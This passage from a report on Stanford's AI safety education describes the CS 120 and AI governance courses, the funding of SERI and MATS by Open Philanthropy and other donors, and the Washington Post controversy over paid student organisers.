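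Robustness means a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone is trying to fool it, and validation means testing whether it does what it should. Both are close to the Center's older interests, and two of its researchers, Robert Moss and Sydney Katz, gave the guest lectures on safety-critical decisions and validation. Fairness is not in any session title, but it appears alongside the limits of data in the course description, so the data lecture in week three probably covered it.

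The class therefore gave alignment and oversight about as much time as data, robustness and validation. This was a large change from Luby's two lectures on AI in the extinction class, which had no technical reading on alignment. But CS 120 was not a course on existential risk. No title mentions extinction or catastrophe, and according to its description, the course mainly covered current methods and their limitations, with some discussion of "what future risks we might face". Week nine did include a lecture on what intelligence is and whether it wants anything, a question Luby had also raised in 2020.

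Students read mostly technical papers, which partly answers Edwards's complaint about forum writing. A third of the grade depended on a final project and a tenth on the quality of two peer reviews, so students also got some practice in the kind of checking he thought the field lacked.

According to a general statement on diversity in the syllabus, much of the writing on existential risk, and on longtermism in particular, was "authored by white male residents of high income countries", and the instructors deliberately chose work by a wider range of scholars. They ask students to consider how each author's social, economic and political position affects their views. The statement gives a reason to ask what such a narrow group might have overlooked, such as how people in poorer countries would weigh distant risks against present ones. It does not show that longtermism is wrong, since a narrow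 group can have a correct idea. Longtermism does not appear in any of the session titles.

The autumn 2025 version drew guests from further afield. Stanford lists two from OpenAI, speaking on AI and mental health, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, speaking on how people get round models' safeguards. Others came from the University of Chicago, Berkeley and Transluce, a research lab that studies how models behave. "Alignment" appeared in only one title, down from three the year before, although Lamparth still taught human preferences and scalable oversight. One guest lectured on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision, which is an alignment problem if an AI system has to serve more than one person.

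Stanford doesn't seem to have published enrolment figures for CS 120. Lamparth asked anyone who wanted to sit in without credit to contact him first, in case the room filled up. This suggests he expected a fair number of people, but the room may just have been small.

### The governance class

In winter 2025 Lamparth and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science, taught a new class called Introduction to AI Governance, which Stanford listed as both STS 14 and CS 134. The other instructors were Edwards, a SERI director, and Sanmi Koyejo, an assistant professor of computer science. Lamparth and Reuel had worked on the escalation research with SAIA's founder.

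The class met once a week for ten weeks. Its syllabus covers copyright and training data, how to test models, the Chinese company DeepSeek, attacks on models' safeguards, and whether developers should release their models for anyone to download. Two weeks dealt with how the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI and with proposals for international rules. Students considered whether the institutions that govern aviation or nuclear energy could serve as examples for governing AI. Researchers connected with SERI had asked a similar question about technology races.

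In the final week, students examined arguments for and against the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. The same lecture also covered what it would take to build human-level AI, likely progress in areas such as autonomous agents, and the implications for regulation, which is a lot for one session. Students still heard both sides, from instructors who included a well-known sceptic of AI takeover. An introductory reading group has less reason to present both sides when the people running it want to recruit its members.

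### After the joint post

Lamparth has since become a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. He still belongs to the Center for AI Safety but no longer holds posts at CISAC and SERI. In 2025–26 he taught CS 120 in the autumn and a new class, AI as Technology Accelerator, in the spring. His schedule for that year did not include his governance class.

It is unclear whether CS 120 is running in 2026–27. Stanford doesn't appear to have announced an instructor or a term. In late November 2026 the course website still showed the autumn 2025 schedule, though the page may just not have been updated. The Center's prospectus lists the class as an autumn course under Lamparth, but it dates from February and still advertises a September 2025 meeting as the next one. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative still lists the class in spring, though it has not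 run in spring since 2024.

If CS 120 has stopped, or depends on one person finding the time, the link between SERI and the computer science department was weaker than it looked. Postdoctoral posts are temporary, so a professor who taught the class every year would be a more lasting sign that the department had taken up the subject. However, the Center's prospectus lists a spring seminar on AI safety, CS 521. Faculty members take turns running it, so it might continue after any one of them leaves.

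Lamparth's concerns also differ quite a bit from those that led Mukobi to start SAIA. In a 2026 interview, Donna Obeid, a programme manager at Hoover, asked him what worried him most over the next two to five years. He named the pressure to use AI before it is safe enough, particularly where nobody can easily check its answers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. He gave mental health support and autonomous military decisions as examples of premature use. He didn't mention AI escaping human control, but he was asked only about the next few years and may have other concerns about the longer term. His work does overlap with alignment, since he studies how AI systems learn what people want and when that learning goes wrong.

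### HAI

HAI has the weakest documented ties to SAIA of the three institutes. It supports student affinity groups, small teams that meet to discuss some aspect of AI, with up to $1,000 a year each for things like lunches, speakers and books. That is an eighth of what SERI pays one summer fellow. Stanford HAI's *Student Affinity Groups* lists the groups for four academic years, starting in 2022–23, when SAIA was new, and includes neither SAIA nor any SERI group.

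SAIA could probably have qualified. A group needs students from two disciplines and a faculty mentor, with no minimum time commitment for the mentor. It is unclear whether SAIA ever applied. HAI's 13 groups for 2025–26 cover subjects as varied as film-making, food, disinformation and jobs, so an alignment group would have fit in. The closest is a group on global AI governance, which Reuel has helped to lead since 2024–25 and which discusses "long-term risks" as well as short-term harms.

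There is also no public sign that HAI gave SAIA money or a place to meet. HAI did, however, help to publicise research that SERI had supported. It published the policy brief on the escalation study and another brief, also listed under Lamparth's name, that scored 24 of the standard tests used to compare AI models. This publicity may have mattered more than $1,000 for lunches, because a policy brief puts research in front of officials who are unlikely to read a workshop paper.

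HAI doesn't seem to have taken an official position on existential risk. It has shown more interest in safety as the Center's engineers understand it. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) is about Kochenderfer's work on AI in high-stakes settings, and he also took part in a reception on AI and safety, announced in Stanford HAI's *HAI Monthly Community Building Reception*. Here too, the connection is through a person, since Kochenderfer is affiliated with both HAI and the Center.

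Rob Reich has even more connections. He is a senior fellow at HAI and an affiliate of the Center, and he has an office in Encina Hall, where SERI's summer fellows have their desks. SERI recommends his course on AI law and policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) sets out that course for autumn 2025, when Koyejo and Reuel were also teaching it. Reich spoke at SERI's symposium in April 2026 and held the November 2026 conversation with Jacob Coxon about slowing AI down. He has plainly been willing to consider fears about AI, but he is a political scientist with several Stanford posts, and nothing suggests that he was speaking for HAI on either occasion.

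## Who paid, and the dispute over donor-funded recruitment

The Stanford programmes relied on outside money as much as Mukobi did. Most of the traceable money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that approached Luby in 2019. Its main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, use another foundation, Good Ventures, to pay for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, so the same grant often appears in both foundations' records.

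### The grants

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records a $250,000 grant to Stanford in December 2019. In January 2021, when SERI had run only one summer programme, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford another $1.5 million. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes the second grant as two years of funding for fellowships, research, speakers, career development and faculty support.

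Other donors gave smaller amounts. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave a combined $125,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021) includes $60,000 for SERI. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists another $333,000 from Tallinn, but the entry is labeled "needs attention", so the figure is less certain.

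MATS received eight awards from Open Philanthropy while it still used SERI's name. Good Ventures lists the two largest, both for MATS's third cohort, in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* and *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*. In the table, BERI stands for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
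|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Stanford University | $250,000 | SERI: student research and speakers |
| Second half of 2020 | Tallinn and McCaleb, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Stanford University | $125,000 | SERI: general support |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy, listed by Good Ventures | SERI | $1,500,000 | SERI: two years of student and faculty work |
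| First half of 2021 | Tallinn, listed by Longterm Wiki | BERI | about $333,000 | SERI: its collaboration with BERI |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | BERI | $60,000 | SERI: stipends, seed grants, a conference and courses |
| March or May 2021 | Open Philanthropy, listed by Good Ventures | BERI | $210,000 | SERI: summer stipends |
| Undated, probably 2021 | Open Philanthropy | SERI | up to $24,000 | SERI: copies of *The Precipice* for a conference |
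| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $400,000 | SERI: summer fellowships |
| Undated, probably 2022 or 2023 | Open Philanthropy | SERI | $630,000 | SERI: general support |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $195,000 | MATS: pilot |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,008,127 | MATS: second cohort |
| October 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $457,380 | MATS: London extension |
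| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy, listed by Good Ventures | BERI | $2,047,268 | MATS: third cohort |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy, listed by Good Ventures | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | MATS: third cohort |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $245,000 | MATS: London extension of the third cohort |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy, listed by Good Ventures | BERI | $428,942 | MATS: fourth cohort |
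| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | MATS: fourth cohort |

The date of the $630,000 gift is a guess, because Open Philanthropy says only that the gift followed the January 2021 grant. That grant covered two years, so SERI would have needed more money around the start of 2023.

The foundations' records also disagree in places. Good Ventures dates the stipend grant to May 2021, but Open Philanthropy later referred to it as March 2021 support. Good Ventures lists the last MATS award as $1,207,840, which is $33,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Open Philanthropy revised the amount of at least one other MATS award after making it, so the difference may reflect another revision.

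MATS received about $7.2 million in grants within 20 months, twice SERI's total of about $3.5 million. MATS's grants come to about $46,000 for each of the roughly 157 people in its first four cohorts. SERI paid a student $7,500 for the summer of 2020, but the MATS figure also covers staff and offices, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable. The MATS figure probably leaves out some costs, since the Long-Term Future Fund had agreed to pay stipends in 2022.

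Open Philanthropy spent more on MATS, which was devoted to AI, than on SERI, which also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and the difference gives some indication of what it wanted to fund. It supported SERI as part of its work on global catastrophic risks in general, and filed most of the MATS awards under risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy has also paid for AI work at Stanford unconnected to either programme. It lists $2,937,000 for a test of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them, and $880,000 for a test of how well they come up with research ideas. It also gave $165,000 for a summer course on the economics of transformative AI. Together, these three awards are worth more than all the SERI funding in the table.

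### Why the money passed through other charities

About $1 million of SERI's $3.5 million went to BERI, and none of the MATS awards went to Stanford. Ozzie Gooen, who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its SERI grant, gives the best explanation. He said that BERI can pay for many things that universities tend not to fund, and that the most prestigious universities sometimes have the most restrictive rules. He had used BERI to pay contractors for a forecasting project, and was confident he couldn't have paid them otherwise.

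Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason for funding BERI's wider work with universities. BERI offers help that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels," according to the wording copied in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*.

This makes sense for the summer fellowship. In 2021 SERI accepted students from anywhere in the world, and a university may find it awkward to pay people who are neither its students nor its staff. MATS had the same problem with nearly all its scholars. Open Philanthropy doesn't explain why the programme needed AI Safety Support, a separate charity, as well as BERI. One may have paid the scholars while the other ran the programme, but that is speculation.

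This arrangement makes the money hard to follow. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists only two grants under SERI's name, worth $2.13 million. Those grants don't include any of the stipends paid through BERI, the $7.2 million for a programme that carried SERI's name, or the grant that launched SERI, which is listed under Stanford University.

### How independent the other funders were

Open Philanthropy gave about 85% of the SERI funding in the table, or 94% excluding the uncertain $333,000. The other donors' grants all date from late 2020 or the first half of 2021. There are few public records of any later support from other donors.

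According to Gooen, Open Philanthropy and BERI both wanted SERI to have more varied funders, which is partly why the Long-Term Future Fund got involved. He wondered whether his fund would add variety, since it could easily defer to Open Philanthropy's judgement, which "would defeat the main benefits of funding diversification."

He was right to worry. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, worked at Open Philanthropy, although she said her views on grants were her own. Gooen checked SERI's reputation by asking people close to Stanford's effective altruism community, who gave it "glowing reviews" but were unlikely to be its harshest critics. Evan Hubinger, a temporary manager in that round, became the first MATS mentor a few months later.

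The Survival and Flourishing Fund was more independent, because Tallinn and McCaleb were spending their own money. It asked six advisers to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. The donors then decided how much weight to give each adviser, and a spreadsheet combined the estimates. The fund designed this process to favour organisations that at least one adviser was excited about, so the grant doesn't show that all six thought highly of SERI. One adviser, Oliver Habryka, also helped run the Long-Term Future Fund the following spring, so even the donors with separate fortunes relied partly on the same people.

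Small donors also have little influence. Gooen made this point about large organisations in the same report, though he thought SERI was still small enough for his grant to be worthwhile. His $60,000 was 4% of what Open Philanthropy had promised three months earlier, so if SERI had disagreed with both funders, it could probably have done without his grant more easily.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which Open Philanthropy has funded for many years, paid Jeyapragasan to organise the student club. This was the club's first paid post.

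FTX's collapse in November 2022 removed one of the field's few other large donors. None of the grants in the table came from FTX or its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and it is unclear whether the Stanford programmes lost money when the company failed. Bankman-Fried had spoken at SERI's conference nine months earlier, so the programmes had at least some reason to worry about their reputation.

### Who pays now, and who paid for SAIA

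It is unclear who has paid for SERI in 2025 and 2026. It still runs the summer fellowship and the symposium, so it evidently has funding, which could come from Stanford, a private donor or Open Philanthropy, which now has a new name. MATS's later funding is easier to separate from Stanford's. For the winter of 2023–24, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631 for the programme and no longer mentioned SERI.

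SAIA's funding is harder to trace. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that SERI sponsored a student group, one of dozens of AI safety clubs that Open Philanthropy had helped support over the previous year. No published grant seems to name SAIA. The closest record is Open Philanthropy's summary of its University Organizer Fellowship, which paid people to run student groups. Organisers around the world received $5,873,322 between 2022 and April 2024, and the summary lists both Stanford University and Stanford Law School among the places.

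The average is roughly $50,000 over about two years for each of the more than 100 places on the list. Stanford's groups may have received much more or much less. The fellowship also covered clubs for effective altruism, longtermism and rationality, so the Stanford entry could refer to SAIA, Stanford EA or both.

### The Washington Post's case

Nitasha Tiku's story for the Post, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), made these payments a public issue. She reported that wealthy technology donors were recruiting students at elite universities to prioritize rogue AI over other threats. Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent" that included think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes, research money and scholarships. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a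 year and a half.

An undergraduate who led a group could earn up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance. The group's budget could reach $100,000 a year. Students could also get free books, travel and places at expenses-paid workshops. When Tiku told Mukobi that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

Tiku also questioned the funder's motives. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, had written in a blog post that in 2016 there was little status or money to gain from working on AI's risks. According to the story, the foundation set out to train young people to join top companies and push for change from inside. Tiku pointed out that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic, one of those companies. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on Lizka's forum post about the story, objected that these conflicts of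 interest arose after Karnofsky's blog post. That is a fair defence of what Karnofsky wrote, but the family tie could still have affected later grants.

The story fits SAIA and MATS better than SERI. Tiku described SERI as supporting student research in AI safety, but only three or four of the nine projects it featured from summer 2021 were about AI. Open Philanthropy's money also didn't ensure that SERI's directors shared its views, since Edwards had doubts about an AI takeover.

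### What the critics objected to

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, objected that "the conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms and drowned out calls to fix them. They cited racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage and AI models trained on artists' work without payment. Other critics told the Post that the movement was unscientific and that its claims could sound more like religion than research.

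Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, said the movement had influenced the culture of AI through social structures built around swapping ideas, with donors paying for many of the resources. One of these resources was AI Safety Fundamentals, a course that an OpenAI employee had developed. Her point applies directly to Stanford, because Mukobi had planned to base SAIA's reading groups on that curriculum. It would stand even if organisers were unpaid, since a reading list can influence students who receive no salary.

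The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected because he thought exaggerated fears would slow AI down, whereas Gebru wanted companies to answer for what they had already built.

A former president of Columbia University's effective altruism club made a related criticism in *University EA groups need fixing*, arguing that student groups had poor standards of reasoning, that retreats could be manipulative and that paying organisers might do harm. These views came mainly from experience at Columbia and conversations with organisers at other selective American universities, so they are not evidence about Stanford. But Stanford's club also ran retreats and had a paid leader, and Jeyapragasan had made some similar criticisms of his own work.

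### Open Philanthropy's reply

Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, told the Post that harms like algorithmic racism deserve a robust response. He argued that these harms and the larger risks both arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the larger risks because others neglected them as speculative. It had funded pandemic work before COVID-19 for similar reasons.

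Aaron Gertler, also of Open Philanthropy, replied at greater length the day after Lizka posted the story on the EA Forum. He accepted half a billion dollars as a fair description of eight years' spending on AI, if work on effective altruism and existential risk is counted as partly about AI. But he said less than 5% had gone to activities for students, such as groups and courses.

The $80,000, he explained, was for someone who took a gap year to organise full time in an expensive city. Most organisers got far less, and nearly all groups had budgets well below $100,000. He gave one American group's budget as typical:

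| Expense | Approximate annual cost |
|---|---|
| Food at events | $2,800 |
| Books and other reading | $1,500 |
| Digital services | $200 |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **$7,500** |

Gertler also denied that work on catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms. He argued that people who worry about large rises in sea level don't distract from today's storms and floods, and that the same safeguards might help with both kinds of AI problem.

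### What the reply settles

Gertler's correction about pay is convincing. In a discussion of Rose's announcement about student groups, a reader quoted the foundation's terms as of late 2024, under which part-time undergraduate organisers in the United States typically received $21 to $27 an hour. Mukobi's plan for SAIA assumed ten hours a week, so an organiser would earn $6,300 to $8,100 over three ten-week terms, about a tenth of the figure in the Post. That is good pay for a student job, slightly more per hour than SERI pays its summer fellows, but not a large income. Rates had been somewhat higher before late 2024.

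Five percent of half a billion dollars is still $25 million, a large sum for student groups and courses. It is unclear whether Gertler counted MATS, since many of its scholars had already graduated. A small share for student activities doesn't refute the claim that donors were building a pipeline, because Tiku had included research money, think tanks and scholarships in it, which give recruits jobs and funding to move on to. Gertler himself hoped that today's students would become "tomorrow's researchers, governance experts, and advocates for safer systems."

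His argument about a shared root problem answers only part of Gebru's objection. If a bank trains a lending model on decades of biased decisions, the model may learn to turn down Black applicants who would have repaid their loans. The bank probably doesn't want that, so better ways of making AI follow its designers' intentions might help. But a company that trains an image generator on artists' work without paying them may get exactly the system it intended. The artists' dispute is with the company, so making the model follow the company's intentions more closely wouldn't help them.

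The comparison with climate change is also incomplete, because the public can worry about both current floods and future sea levels, but a student has only one career at a time and a foundation has to divide its budget. Whether AI safety drew people away from AI ethics is therefore an empirical question, and there is little evidence about it at Stanford. Mukobi, the main student in the Post's story, had previously wanted to work on alternatives to meat. If AI safety drew him away from another cause, it was animal welfare, which Open Philanthropy also funds.

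Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about whether the story was fair. Nathan Young thought it was "within tolerance" and fairly supportive in tone. Kaufman thought it was factually careful but leaned against the movement. He pointed out that the Post's description of extinction from AI as "purely hypothetical" is true of anything that might wipe out humanity. This is a good point about the wording, but it doesn't show that the risk is large enough to justify the spending.

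### Dependence on one funder

Neither Levine nor Gertler addressed how much of this work relied on a single foundation. A dominant funder can do harm without giving orders, because people who expect to need another grant may avoid criticising its priorities, and projects it doesn't like may never start. Edwards's public scepticism suggests that SERI's directors felt free to disagree, but they were established academics with careers outside the field. A student who hoped to work in AI safety had much more reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought.

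Universities commonly take foundation money, and Ford Foundation grants had helped to build CISAC itself. Foundations less often pay undergraduates to interest their classmates in a cause. A student paid to do this has a financial reason not to change their mind about the cause, and classmates may not know about the payment.

Open Philanthropy itself eventually changed course, announcing in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) that it would stop paying stipends to undergraduate organisers. It would keep covering AI safety groups' expenses, and the Centre for Effective Altruism would take over funding for effective altruism clubs. This single decision in December 2024 changed the terms for student groups in many countries at once because they depended on one funder.

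Rose called the decision difficult. Open Philanthropy still thought student groups were often very effective and that stipends had "meaningful value". But other student societies rarely paid undergraduates for part-time organising. The organisers were already asking people to consider unusual ideas, and Rose thought it would be better if they didn't also have to defend their pay. This comes close to accepting one of the Post's criticisms, though Rose didn't mention the story.

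One reader objected that the decision should exempt students in financial need, because unpaid organising favours those whose families can support them, and organising experience helps people get jobs in the movement. Habryka also objected, arguing that choosing less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal wastes money and is slightly deceptive. Another reader replied that an organiser's main job is to attract people to altruism, which is harder when the organiser earns an unusually good wage for a student. This reply is plausible, since Open Philanthropy had reportedly found the difference between paid and unpaid organisers' contributions "substantive, not enormous".

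The objection about financial need is the strongest of these. Capping stipends at ordinary campus wages and limiting them to students who needed the money would have removed much of the embarrassment and kept the job open to students who can't afford to work unpaid.

In January 2025 Rose added that graduate organisers of groups outside effective altruism could still receive stipends, because paying graduate students is more normal and their time is usually worth more. Under these rules, Open Philanthropy could pay a master's student to run SAIA but not an undergraduate. Mukobi was an undergraduate when he founded the group and a master's student in its second year.
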